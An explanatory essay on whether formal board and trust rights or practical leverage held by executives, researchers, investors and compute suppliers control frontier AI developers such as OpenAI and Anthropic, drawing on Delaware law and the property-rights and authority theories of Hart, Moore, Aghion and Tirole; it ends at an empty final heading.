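# Board seats and formal governance rights versus operational control of frontier AI systems

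## How boards, shares and trusts govern a company, and what it takes to run an AI model

Corporate governance is the set of rules that determine who may act for a company and who may replace them. At most companies, shareholders elect a board of directors, the board appoints a chief executive, and the chief executive directs the managers and staff. Two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have changed who chooses the board, on the theory that a board partly insulated from profit-seeking shareholders will make safer decisions. At OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, a charity chooses the directors. At Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, a trust elects most of the directors, and its trustees have no financial stake in the company.

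A seat on such a board, or a vote on who fills it, is a *formal governance right*, a power that comes from law, charter or contract. *Operational control* is the practical ability to decide how a company trains, instructs, releases, restricts or shuts down an AI system. *De facto power* is the influence of anyone who can withhold something the company needs, whatever their legal position.

Some observers argue that a board majority can ultimately decide what a company does with its *frontier models*, the most capable AI models at the time. Others reply that staff, executives, investors and computing suppliers can defeat a decision by refusing to carry it out, or that a formal right is binding only if an outsider can enforce it.

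### From shareholders to staff

Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial company are both Delaware corporations, so Delaware law supplies the basic rules. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, a corporation's business is managed "by or under the direction of" its board. In nearly every large company, directors work part-time and other people manage the business under their direction. Laster and Zeberkiewicz explain in *The Rights and Duties of Blockholder Directors* (2014) that directors do their job by appointing officers, approving goals and plans, and monitoring results, and that the law does not expect them to take part in most decisions. A director can therefore affect an AI model only through other people.

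Shareholders elect directors at an annual meeting, under the Delaware Code's *§ 211. Meetings of stockholders* and the sections that follow it. Holders of a majority of the votes can normally remove a director between elections, with or without a reason. If two people claim the same office, Delaware's business court, the Court of Chancery, decides who holds it.

### What one director can do, and what takes a majority

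Even a director acting alone is entitled to proper notice of meetings, to attend and speak at them, and to see the information the job requires. If the company refuses to open its records, the director can go to court, where the company must prove that the director's purpose is improper. A shareholder who wants more than the stock ledger or the list of shareholders must first prove a proper purpose. The other directors cannot shut out a colleague, even one they would certainly outvote. In 2013 the Court of Chancery stopped Morgans Hotel Group from carrying out a deal that its board had approved, citing inadequate notice and other failures of process.

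No director can give the company an order alone; the board must vote. By default, a majority of all directors makes a quorum, and a majority of those present decides. On a board of seven, four directors can hold a valid meeting and three of the four can bind the company, unless its charter or bylaws require more. The board can act without a meeting only if all seven consent in writing. A charter can also give some directors more votes than others. For example, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), Anthropic's chief executive could break a tied board vote before the company's stock market listing in November 2026.

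A board can dismiss a chief executive by ordinary majority vote and need not warn the executive first. Eldon Klaassen was chief executive of Allegro Development and held most of its votes when his fellow directors removed him without warning at a regular board meeting. The Delaware Supreme Court let the removal stand in 2014. Klaassen had waited too long to sue, and directors have no right to advance notice of a regular meeting's agenda unless the bylaws grant one. A majority shareholder removed as chief executive can still try to replace the directors, as Klaassen did with partial success.

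### Whom a director serves

In Delaware, a director appointed by an investor owes duties of care and loyalty to the company and its shareholders as a whole, not to that investor alone. *Delaware Law Alert* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes two rulings from spring 2026 that applied this rule. In one, investors who held a special class of shares complained that "their" director had voted with the rest of the board to reduce and then eliminate that class's privileges. The court found that the director had never owed them any special protection. In the other, an investor had placed an employee on a three-member board. The company alleged that this director had blocked urgent financing because the investor would not approve it, and that the company had to close as a result. The court allowed claims against both the director and the investor to proceed.

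So the appointing party can pick someone whose judgment it trusts, and can talk to them, but cannot safely give them instructions. That person may also change their mind after seeing the company from inside. Laster and Zeberkiewicz recount how Air Products, trying to buy its rival Airgas against the wishes of the Airgas board, persuaded shareholders to elect three of its nominees as directors. The three questioned the other directors, studied the numbers, and requested and got new advisers. They then agreed with the rest of the board that the offer was too low.

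### Unequal shares, observers, charities and trusts

Each share carries one vote unless the charter provides otherwise, and under the Delaware Code's *§ 151. Classes and series of stock* a company may issue classes with full, limited or no voting power. Founders commonly keep a class with ten votes per share. If these shares make up a fraction *b* of the total and the rest carry one vote each, the founders' class has 10*b*/(1 + 9*b*) of the votes. This is a majority once *b* exceeds one eleventh, so about 9% of the shares is enough to control every ordinary vote. In 2025, 41% of companies going public in the United States had more than one class of shares, compared with roughly 10% over the previous 45 years, according to figures that Lichtenberg (2026) cites in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

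SpaceX, the rocket company that bought Elon Musk's AI developer xAI in February 2026, has a class of shares that carry ten votes each. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the holders of these shares elect a majority of the board. Musk controls this class, and Fortune (2026) reported that he had 85% of all votes before the company's share offering. Only this class can remove Musk from office, so he could lose the job only by voting for his own removal, as critics of this arrangement pointed out in a letter described by Fortune (2026).

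A class of shares can also have the right to elect particular directors, and then only that class can remove them without cause. Anthropic's trust relies on this. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its listing, the trust's special share elects a majority of the board but carries no economic rights, while a single share owned by the co-founders' company carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters.

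A *board observer* has less than any of these. Observers may attend meetings and read papers, but they have no vote, owe no duty to the company, and see only what their contract allows. Gasaway and Winter explain in *The Board Observer* (2025) that these contracts often exclude legal advice and trade secrets. At an AI developer, those exclusions could cover much of what an observer would want to know.

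A charity has no shareholders. Its directors owe their duties to its charitable purpose, and typically only a fellow director or the state attorney general can sue to enforce them, as the Harvard Law Review chapter *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* explains. A nonprofit can still own or control an ordinary company and choose its board. The OpenAI Foundation, for example, appoints every director of OpenAI's commercial company and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

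Both that commercial company and Anthropic are *public benefit corporations*. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by the company's conduct and a public purpose written into the charter. This form gives directors room to put safety ahead of profit but puts little pressure on them to do so, because it gives the people affected no right to sue and courts defer heavily to how directors balance these interests. Anthropic has acknowledged that the form does not make directors accountable to anyone beyond the shareholders, and gave this as a reason for creating its trust.

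The trust is also unusual because it is a *purpose trust*, which exists to further an aim and has no beneficiaries. Beneficiaries of an ordinary trust can take a negligent trustee to court. Because a purpose trust has none, its founding document must name someone else to enforce it. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an account by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the company's outside lawyers, reports that the original design gave this role to the company and to groups of large, long-standing shareholders. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* finds the choice curious. Shareholders might well sue trustees who cost the company money, but they would presumably not sue those who let a profitable but unsafe plan go ahead.

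### What it takes to run a model

A model is a very large file of numbers, called the *model weights*, which the developer sets by training. Anyone with a copy of the file and enough computers can run the model. It therefore matters a great deal which employees can read or copy the file and which outside firms have a claim on it. Microsoft, for example, has intellectual property rights to OpenAI's models through 2032 under terms announced in October 2025, as Chambers reports in *OpenAI restructures as public-benefit corporation and extends Microsoft partnership*.

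The file does nothing without *compute*, the chips and data centres on which developers train and run models. Few developers own enough of it. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. One of Anthropic's suppliers, SpaceX, also owns a direct competitor. SpaceX's contract with Anthropic was worth $1.25 billion a month, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026).

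Once the computers are in place, researchers still have to make many technical choices, including what data to train on, how long to train, which behaviour to reward and which tests to run. Developers also write down how a model ought to behave, including what it should refuse and whose instructions take priority. These rules affect the model only when someone turns them into training examples, or into the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation. Someone must then check whether the behaviour has changed. A board could adopt a new rule in an afternoon, but it would still depend on the research staff for every later step, including the report on whether the rule worked.

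*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes how OpenAI decides whether to release a model. An internal advisory group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, and the chief executive or a delegate makes the decision. A safety committee of the parent charity can order a halt even when the model meets the company's own thresholds. It is harder to establish who makes the final decision at Anthropic. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, had seen no explicit requirement that management defer to the board.

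### Stopping a release, step by step

Suppose a developer has trained a new model, internal tests suggest it is dangerous, and one director wants to stop the launch.

The director has to know about the tests. Employees ran them and wrote them up, and although a director may ask for any relevant record, it is difficult to ask for one that nobody has mentioned. Delaware law also protects directors who rely in good faith on what officers and staff report, so a director who is told that all is well has little legal reason to investigate. At this stage, the director depends on the cooperation of the testers and their managers.

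Next, the director needs votes from three colleagues if all seven board members are present, and those colleagues may have heard a more favorable account from the chief executive. OpenAI also has a second route, through the charity's safety committee.

If the vote succeeds, the chief executive must pass the order on. A board can dismiss one who refuses, and a court can confirm who holds the office. Mayer Brown describes a third ruling from 2026 on a similar situation, in which the chief executive of a family business had kept control by arranging an employee walkout and a customer boycott. When a repeat seemed likely, the outside directors voted to remove him, and the court upheld their decision. The judgment settled only who held the job and could not oblige any employee to stay. A walkout is a greater threat to a developer than to most businesses if its researchers can find work elsewhere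 within days.

After the chief executive, the board depends on the engineers who can put the model on the servers. A halt is about the easiest order a board could give them. A launch needs many people to do skilled work, so they can halt it just by not doing that work. An order to retrain the model to remove the danger, or to withdraw a model that customers already use, would be harder to enforce.

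Outside firms may also have to refrain from running the model. If a cloud company holds a copy of the weights and a right to sell access, its contract determines whether the board's decision binds it. Some developers have published their weights for anyone to download, and nobody can recall the downloaded copies.

Finally, the halt has to last. Investors may press for a reversal, staff may threaten to leave, and whoever elects the directors can replace them with people who will lift the halt. How long it lasts depends on who has that vote and how much loss the company can withstand in the meantime.

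### Who holds what in late 2026

At Meta and xAI, the controlling shareholder is also the chief executive, so formal rights and operational control seldom diverge. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent, whose founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin have long held most of the votes between them. OpenAI and Anthropic deliberately gave the power to choose directors to people who do not run the company, and most of the evidence about the dispute comes from those two companies.

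| Developer | Main formal rights | Main practical levers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation appoints and removes all directors of the commercial company; its safety committee can halt a release | The chief executive decides on releases; research staff; Microsoft, with rights to the models and about 27% of the shares in October 2025 |
| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of seven directors; the co-founders' share carries 50.1% of general votes, including those for the other three | Co-founders in the top executive posts; research staff; computing suppliers, among them SpaceX |
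| Google DeepMind | Alphabet owns it; Page and Brin lead Alphabet's shareholder vote | Alphabet's management, with its own chips and data centres; research staff |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes | Zuckerberg as chief executive; research staff; chip suppliers |
| xAI | SpaceX owns it; Musk controls SpaceX's shareholder votes and elects a majority of its board | Musk as chief executive of SpaceX; SpaceX's own data centres; research staff |

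## The view that formal rights are real power

Holders of this view argue that boards have real power even though directors do not run an AI company from day to day. They reason that someone has to decide the cases nobody planned for, that the law gives those decisions to the board, and that executives who know this adjust their behavior in advance. The economic part of the argument comes from property rights theory, which Oliver Hart developed with Sanford Grossman and John Moore. This work helped win Hart a share of the 2016 Nobel prize in economics.

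### Who decides what the contract leaves out

Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, start from the fact that no contract covers everything. They distinguish specific rights, which the contract spells out, from residual rights, which cover whatever it omits. Suppose a publisher hires a printer to produce a fixed number of copies of a book, then learns that a second print run would be profitable. The contract does not mention a second run, so whoever owns the printing press decides whether to print more. Grossman and Hart define ownership as holding these *residual rights of control*.

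An AI developer's written commitments have similar gaps. A safety policy can set a pass mark for an existing test, but it cannot specify a response to a danger that nobody thought to test for. Anthropic's charter calls for "responsible" development, and someone has to decide what that means for a particular model.

*Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) uses a luxury yacht as an example. In a two-person version, a chef can spend 150 to learn a cuisine that would raise the yacht's earnings by 240. The skill is useless on any other boat, and the chef and the yacht's owner cannot agree in advance on how to share the gain.

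If the chef owns the yacht, the chef keeps the whole 240 and is 90 better off. If someone else owns it, the two must bargain after the chef has spent the 150. Neither can earn the extra 240 without the other, so if they bargain as equals, each gets 120 and the chef loses 30. A chef who expects this won't learn the cuisine, even though doing so would create 90 of value. The owner's right to dismiss the chef or lock the galley changes what the chef does even if the owner never uses it.

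In Hart and Moore's model, an owner's only right is to keep other people from using the asset. Their examples include a machine, a building and an insurance company's client list. Model weights fit this description well, because the company decides who can use them. A researcher who resigns takes a great deal of knowledge but has no right to take the weights.

Hart and Moore also separate control of an asset from a claim on its profits. The two usually go together, but Anthropic's trust is close to a pure case of separation because it has votes and no claim on profits.

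### From owners to directors

Grossman and Hart describe shareholders as holding control of a company as a group and delegating it to the board. Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, applies the theory to investors. An investor in a coal mine cannot list in a contract every way the manager might waste the money, but can ask for votes, which bring the power to limit the manager's pay or replace the manager. Tirole (1999), in *Incomplete Contracts*, likewise treats voting rights and board powers as ways for outsiders to control insiders.

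This step from owners to directors has weak points. The formal models assume that both sides can see what the contract left out, but a part-time director may not know that a problem exists. Bengt Holmström, who shared the 2016 prize with Hart, argues in *The Firm as a Subeconomy* (1999) that Hart and Moore's model, taken literally, explains why individuals own assets but not why firms do. A board is even further from the model's single owner, because its members may own nothing and can act only by majority. *Boundaries of the Firm Revisited* adds that ownership is only one of several sources of incentives. At an AI developer, the others might include pay in shares, professional reputation and belief in the company's mission.

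Hart has nevertheless applied the view to AI. In April 2025, he and more than 30 others signed *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter against OpenAI's plan to end its nonprofit's control of the business. They argued that no amount of money would serve the nonprofit's purpose better than control of a leading AI company. In a separate statement, quoted in Obsolete's *OpenAI Alums, Nobel Laureates Urge Regulators to Save Company's Nonprofit Structure*, Hart called the change "dangerous". The economist Luigi Zingales, who also signed the letter, argued that the existing cap on investors' profits, 100 times their investment, hardly restricted fundraising. He concluded that the point of moving control was to escape the duty to benefit humanity. On May 5, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control, as the signatories noted in an update, *Not For Private Gain* (2025).

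### Whose signature counts

The legal argument starts from the fact that a company can act only through people. A bank that lends to it or a supplier that rents it computers needs to know that the person signing can bind the company, and that authority comes from the board, usually through the chief executive. The law protects outsiders who reasonably believe that an officer has authority, but that belief is hardly reasonable once they know the board has dismissed the officer. A dismissed chief executive who refused to leave could not lawfully sell new shares, sign a contract for another data centre or license the model weights to another firm. Staff might still follow such a person, but the dismissed executive would have no right to the company's money, computers or models.

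Outside institutions also treat the right to fill board seats as control. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on Anthropic's prospectus, explains that the trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules. That status exempts Anthropic from having an independent committee nominate its directors, and the company has used the exemption to put an insider, its president and co-founder Daniela Amodei, on its nominating committee.

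### Power that nobody has to use

A chief executive who expects to lose the job over an unsafe launch may never propose it. Political scientists call this the rule of anticipated reactions. Hart and Moore build the same idea into their theory, in which workers act partly in the interest of whoever can later shut them out of the assets they need, because this improves the workers' position the next time they bargain.

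Even a small chance of dismissal can deter a chief executive. Suppose the executive values an early launch at 10 and the job at 100, and thinks the board would dismiss them for launching with probability *p*. Launching is then worth 10 − 100*p* to the executive, who will hold back if *p* is above 10%. The directors need not vote, but the executive must believe that they would find out and that enough of them would act.

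On this view, formal rights also give weight to advice. Anthropic says its trustees advise the board and the company's leaders on critical decisions. Executives can ignore this advice, but they may listen more carefully to advisers who can replace most of the directors.

### Anthropic's case for changing who elects the board

Anthropic began its 2023 announcement of the trust by describing how company law makes directors answer to shareholders. Shareholders can elect directors, remove them, and sue them for breach of duty, and companies often pay directors in stock. All of this pushes directors to put shareholders' financial interests first.

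Anthropic argued that this does limited harm where the people affected can look after themselves. Customers, workers and suppliers can demand prices and terms that reflect what a deal costs them. Members of the public have no contract with an AI developer, so they cannot charge it for the risks it imposes on them. Anthropic expects ordinary corporate governance to serve the public less well as those risks grow, and it thinks the risks from AI could be unprecedented.

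Anthropic judged that being a public benefit corporation was not enough to correct this, so it gave a trust, which it calls "a different kind of stockholder", the power to fill board seats. Morley and colleagues, the lawyers who helped design the trust, describe this change as Anthropic's main innovation. A director who wants to keep one of those seats has to consider the trustees' judgment.

Anthropic expected the trustees to matter in extreme cases, not to intervene in everyday business. It expected them to give the company's leaders a reason to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks, or to secure them against theft by foreign states, even if a competitor launched first.

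This plan works through selection and reappointment, and it changes only one of the pressures that Anthropic listed. The trustees decide who fills most seats, but the announcement describes no change to shareholders' lawsuits or to payment in stock, so both may still lead directors to prioritise the share price. The directors and the chief executive also have influence over the trustees, who must consult them when choosing new trustees. Morley and colleagues call the arrangement "a kind of modest experiment".

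### What outsiders cannot see

Anticipation is hard to verify because the public record can look the same whether or not the board has power. If a developer delays a model without a board vote, the chief executive may have feared the board, agreed with it from the start, or delayed for commercial reasons.

Outsiders trying to judge who controls Anthropic have had little to go on besides formal rights. Four days before the company filed its prospectus, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, reported that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had enormous influence under rules that remained undisclosed. Earlier that month, loops had noted that the trust agreement was not public. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the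 trust, and that Anthropic had never shown publicly that the trustees could do anything stockholders disliked. After reading the prospectus, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

Supporters can reply that secrecy hides the trust's influence from outsiders without reducing it, because that influence depends on what Anthropic's executives believe, and they know the terms. The reply is sound, but it supports the critics equally well, because the executives would also know if the terms were weak.

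A better reply is that people will give things up for formal rights. Hart cites a study by Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg of investments in technology start-ups. The contracts often gave the investor control of the board if earnings or net worth fell below a set level, and returned control to the founder as results improved. According to Obsolete, investors had put more than $46 billion into OpenAI, and those who supplied most of it could reportedly ask for their money back if the company did not restructure by certain deadlines. Investors probably wouldn't negotiate such terms if formal rights had no effect. Still, the start-up contracts show what investors expected, not whether they got their way. OpenAI's restructuring was also reportedly going to lift the limit on investors' profits, so the deadlines do not show how much investors cared about control alone.

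### When dismissal would destroy the company

Hart concedes that the right to dismiss someone is worth little if the company cannot do without them. If a coal mine's manager is indispensable, buying the mine achieves little, because the manager can demand a huge raise for following the new owner's orders.

The yacht shows how much depends on this. Suppose someone other than the chef owns it, and it earns 240 with the trained chef on board. With a replacement it would earn *r*, and on another boat the chef could earn *w*. Working together is worth 240 − *r* − *w* more than parting. If the two share that gain equally, the owner receives

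*r* + (240 − *r* − *w*)/2 = (240 + *r* − *w*)/2.

If a replacement would do nearly as well (*r* = 200) and the chef has nowhere to go (*w* = 0), the owner gets 220. If nobody can replace the chef (*r* = 0) and another boat would pay the chef 200 (*w* = 200), the owner has the same legal rights but gets 20.

At an AI developer, *r* corresponds to what the company could still do after losing its chief executive and everyone who left in protest, and *w* to what those people could do elsewhere. OpenAI's directors faced a low *r* and a high *w* in November 2023, when they dismissed Sam Altman and reinstated him within days. The theory therefore supports the claim that a formal right improves its holder's bargaining position but does not guarantee that the holder wins, which is a more limited claim than the view's boldest supporters make.

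Supporters can reasonably answer that few people are wholly indispensable. Hart thinks managers are typically replaceable to some degree, and AI researchers who leave need to get weights and compute from somewhere. Supporters can also point out that directors can raise *r* before a crisis, for example by preparing a successor and getting to know the senior staff.

The other answer is that directors who put a mission ahead of profit can credibly threaten action that would ruin the company, if they would accept that loss to prevent a greater harm. An owner who cares only about money will not carry out such a threat, and the chief executive knows it. A board without a financial stake could therefore be stronger than an ordinary one, provided that its members resist pressure from staff and investors.

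The theory does not imply that such a board is the best owner, however. Hart and Moore argue that it may be efficient for indispensable people to own the assets, even if they make no important investment themselves. Everyone else needs their agreement whoever owns the assets. If another person is the owner, the others must share their gains with one more party and have less reason to invest. For an AI developer, this argument would favour ownership by founders whom the company cannot replace. But the model includes only the gains of people who take part in the bargain, and Anthropic created the trust because the public does not take part.

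### What would count against the view

The theory predicts that a board will back down when its staff are irreplaceable, so such a case does not refute it. The theory would be weakened if a board lost to executives and staff it could easily have replaced. It would also be weakened if a majority of the board ordered a halt and never withdrew the order, yet the company released the model anyway and those responsible kept their jobs.

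A change in who elects the directors offers another test. If the new electors clearly disagreed with management about some risk, and the company's decisions on that risk stayed the same for years, the right to elect directors would seem to give the electors no real power. Private records would be the most direct evidence of whether executives anticipate how directors or trustees will react. Emails or minutes disclosed in a lawsuit, for example, might show executives planning a contested release without considering those reactions.

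## The view that power lies with those the company cannot replace

The opposing view starts from Hart's concession that the right to dismiss people is worth little when the company cannot do without them. Its supporters think AI developers are usually in this position. They add that directors usually defer long before anyone threatens to leave, because the people they oversee know more than they do.

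### How a board can keep every right and decide little

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over the decision. In their model, a principal holds the right to decide and an agent looks for projects to propose. They give a board and its management as one example.

At first neither the board nor management knows which projects are good, and some are so bad that an uninformed board would rather do nothing than pick one at random. The board investigates and learns what every project is worth with probability *E*; otherwise it learns nothing. Management does the same with probability *e*. An informed board picks its own favourite, so the board decides a share *E* of cases. If only management is informed, it proposes its favourite, and the board accepts because that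 project is on average better for the board than none. Management therefore decides a share (1 − *E*)*e*. In the remaining (1 − *E*)(1 − *e*), neither is informed and no project goes ahead.

Suppose that part-time directors inform themselves on one question in ten (*E* = 0.1) and full-time managers on eight in ten (*e* = 0.8). Of 100 questions, the board has the right to overrule management on all of them but decides only 10. Management decides 0.9 × 80 = 72, and the remaining 18 go undecided.

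How much the board loses by this depends on how closely its aims match management's. In Aghion and Tirole's model, α is the fraction of its best possible gain that the board can expect from management's preferred option. With α = 0.6, the board gets 0.1 + 0.72 × 0.6 = 0.532 of that gain, averaged over all the questions. If it gave management the right to decide, and both sides investigated as often as before, it would get 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5, where the last term covers questions on which only the board is informed and management takes its advice. The right is therefore worth just 0.032, or *Ee*(1 − α), because it changes the outcome only when both sides are informed and want different things.

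Directors could investigate more, but they have less reason to when management is good. An uninformed board already expects α*e* = 0.48 of its best gain, so finding out for itself adds 0.52. It would add only 0.28 if management's aims were closer to the board's (α = 0.9). Overload and urgency also make directors more dependent on management. Aghion and Tirole remark that directors who wait for the annual report before getting involved usually have to rubber-stamp it.

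Management may prefer its board to stay uninformed. If the board is informed, it makes the choice itself, and management can expect a fraction β of its own best gain. If the board is uninformed, management gets its full best gain with probability *e*, the chance that it has a favourite to propose and the board accepts it. When β is 0.6 and *e* is 0.8, management does better if the board stays uninformed, and it can make that more likely without lying, by keeping quiet about anything that would make the board's investigation easier.

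Aghion and Tirole mention one exception in a footnote. If one project would seriously harm the board and management can prove which one it is, even an uninformed board can refuse to approve anything until management has ruled that project out. Similarly, directors with no technical training could refuse every release that comes without evidence on a particular danger, but they would have to know which danger to ask about and be able to check the evidence.

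### Power from access

That model does not require management to be hard to replace. The argument about replaceability comes from *Power in a Theory of the Firm* (Rajan and Zingales, 1998), which argues that ownership is only one source of power inside a firm. Another is *access* to a critical resource, meaning the opportunity to use it or work with it.

Suppose an AI developer gives an engineer access to its training system. The engineer learns how the system fails and how to fix it, and after two years it runs much worse without them. The company still owns the system, but the engineer can now withhold expertise the company needs. Rajan and Zingales think access can motivate people better than ownership does, because the power gained from access depends more on making the right investment. They also think ownership can discourage people from specialising.

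Rajan and Zingales use the theory to explain why a third party might own a firm's assets, so it is not an argument against giving formal rights to a charity or a trust. It implies, however, that such an owner will share power with whoever has become necessary to the firm.

Maurice Saatchi left the advertising agency Saatchi & Saatchi in the 1990s after a clash with shareholders, and many key executives and some important clients left too. The shareholders kept their legal ownership of the agency, but it had lost a sizeable part of its business.

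A board could limit this kind of power by spreading knowledge among more people, so that no small group becomes essential. But managers decide day to day who works on what, and a company racing to finish a model has little time to train others to do the same work.

### What each group can withhold

If several hundred researchers resign together, the company may lose its ability to train its next model. Shares give them a common reason to act. In February 2024, a sale of OpenAI employees' shares valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*. Employees who earn only a salary have reason to prefer a cautious employer, because they could lose their jobs if a gamble fails. Researchers with valuable shares and plenty of other job offers have much less reason to prefer caution.

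Executives control much of what the board learns, and they can also influence who joins it. Choosing a director is the kind of decision that Aghion and Tirole describe. Trustees who know few people in AI may ask the chief executive for names and choose from those. The trustees have the right to choose, but the chief executive has determined most of the result by drawing up the shortlist. After several such appointments, the board and management will agree more often, and an outsider could wrongly conclude that management has accepted the board's priorities.

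Investors can decline to join the next funding round. Weiss (2026), in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, uses the term "alignment stewards" for directors and trustees whose job is to put the public interest ahead of profit. He argues that even stewards who want exactly what society wants may give in if the company would otherwise fail. They may have good reason to, since less careful competitors could then take its customers and hire its researchers.

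Suppliers can withhold the compute an AI company depends on. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* recounts that Altman once told an interviewer OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its server access. Weiss points out that large technology companies often invest for strategic reasons, such as early access to new technology or a market for their own services. A cap on their profits, such as the one OpenAI used to have, therefore does little to change their aims.

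### Legal scholars on the drift towards profit

Hart and Zingales introduced the term "amoral drift" in 2017 for the way listed companies lose their social commitments. A bidder might offer a premium for the shares of a "clean" company, planning to make it dirtier and more profitable. Each shareholder owns too little to affect the outcome, feels little responsibility for it, and sells. Directors who foresee this make the company dirtier themselves, so that no bidder can offer more. Hart and Zingales suggested defences that move power away from ordinary shareholders, for example to a board modelled on a charitable foundation's.

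*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic adopted this kind of defence against the wrong people. As private companies, they had no large body of dispersed shareholders, but they did have "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers who own a share of future profits and also provide something scarce. Weakening the shareholders left nobody to counterbalance this group. The chapter treats OpenAI's reinstatement of Altman as a probable example, but concedes that outsiders can only speculate about what happened.

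The chapter also discusses remedies and the problems with each. A company could award staff more shares for meeting safety goals, but safety is hard to measure, and such awards usually cover three years while some dangers may take decades to appear. Or it could pay staff and suppliers in cash, raised by selling debt that converts into shares if the founders abandon the mission. Conversion would dilute the existing shareholders, giving them a reason to defend the mission, but it would be difficult to find enough investors willing to buy such debt.

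*AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance*, by the law professor Roberto Tallarita (2023), reached a similar conclusion soon after the OpenAI crisis. Matteo Gatti's review in Jotwell sets out the reasoning. A company can commit to limiting its pursuit of profit, but a rival can hire its people and use their knowledge without those limits. By hiring Altman and his team, Microsoft would in effect have bought OpenAI without paying its shareholders. Stricter rules would not solve this, because investors would instead fund companies whose rules left more room for profit.

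Tallarita still sees some use in better boards, and recommends directors who think differently and give the job more time. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, such directors would raise *E*. But he doubts that a board's residual right to decide would help if an AI system became uncontrollable, since the company might be unable to switch it off. Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023) quotes him as writing that corporate governance cannot be "a long-term substitute for the public governance of catastrophic risks".

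Weiss adds that stewards may lack competence as well as leverage. They have less reason than founders to ignore a danger for profit, but they know less about the product and may not notice one. *GenAI Models and the Hybrid Governance Trap* (Levine-Schnur and Ofir, 2025) goes further and calls the influence of public-interest directors "largely symbolic".

Most of these writers rely heavily on what happened at OpenAI over a few days in 2023, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had drawn on separate cases. A dispute in February 2026 between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense provides another case. Goldblatt, in *The Inverted Benefit Corporation*, observes that Anthropic resisted the government's demands, while OpenAI, which had the more elaborate governance structure, did not visibly resist. He credits "leadership conviction, not corporate form". That supports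 the claim that executives matter more than the structure above them. It fits less well with the claim that whoever can threaten a company's business gets their way, because Anthropic's leader accepted a risk to the company's survival.

### How often the threat is credible

Critics of this view can point out that employees have this leverage only if they can coordinate and have somewhere else to go. A researcher who resigns alone over a board decision may give up valuable shares and change nothing. Suppose the board would back down only if 300 people left. Each of them might be willing to leave only if the other 299 did, so employees who are unhappy with the board may still do nothing. To act together, they need to learn one another's intentions quickly. They also need an employer that can hire hundreds of people at once and give them enough compute to continue their work, which very few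 companies could do.

A company has little to fear from one investor's refusal when others are waiting to invest. *When Everyone Wants In* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin, reports that sought-after AI founders are cutting back investors' protections. Some deals let investors veto a sale of the company only if the sale would return less than a set multiple of their money. Anthropic created its trust as part of a 2023 funding round that raised $450 million, when the median round at that stage was $25 million, according to figures Weiss cites. Those investors accepted a loss of control that ordinary start-up investors would have resisted.

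A supplier that cuts off a developer loses a large customer and endangers its own investment. Microsoft's share price fell when news of Altman's dismissal broke, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, even though Microsoft had not made the decision.

In one case, directors with no such leverage used their formal rights to great effect. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) describes how the consumer goods company Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000 and agreed to a board of independent directors who would choose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In July 2021, the directors announced over Unilever's objections that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Boycotts, lawsuits and sales of Unilever securities by several US states followed, and Unilever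 lost billions of dollars in market value, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth.

Fried and Reiter conclude that critics who expect mission-minded directors to do too little have overlooked the risk that they will do too much. The directors' formal rights did let them start a very expensive fight, but they lost it to Unilever, which had kept control of operations and finance. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee everything it needed to sell the ice cream in Israel permanently.

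Supporters of the leverage view have a good reply to the point about coordination. Staff need only threaten to leave, and signing a letter is much easier than resigning. Owning shares also makes much of the organising unnecessary, because a decision that might wipe out their value alarms every holder on the same day. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff signed such a letter in November 2023, when they had a promise of jobs at Microsoft. If directors expect a revolt, they may never take the vote that would provoke one, so walkouts could be rare because the threat works. This is the same argument about anticipated reactions, applied to staff instead of the board, and it is just as hard to verify.

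The reply is less convincing for smaller disputes. Staff may unite to save a popular chief executive and the value of their shares, but a three-month delay to one model threatens neither, and many researchers might favour it. Mass resignation is therefore a plausible check on decisions that endanger the whole company, but it does little to explain whether most safety proposals are adopted.

Even where employees cannot coordinate or have no rival employer to join, supporters of this view can cite Aghion and Tirole's argument about information. A board that learns about one question in ten will leave most questions to management, even if every manager is easy to replace. This is the stronger half of the view, but also the half a board can do most about. Directors could hire their own technical staff, commission outside tests, or refuse to approve a release until they have seen specified results.

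### Evidence that would weaken the view

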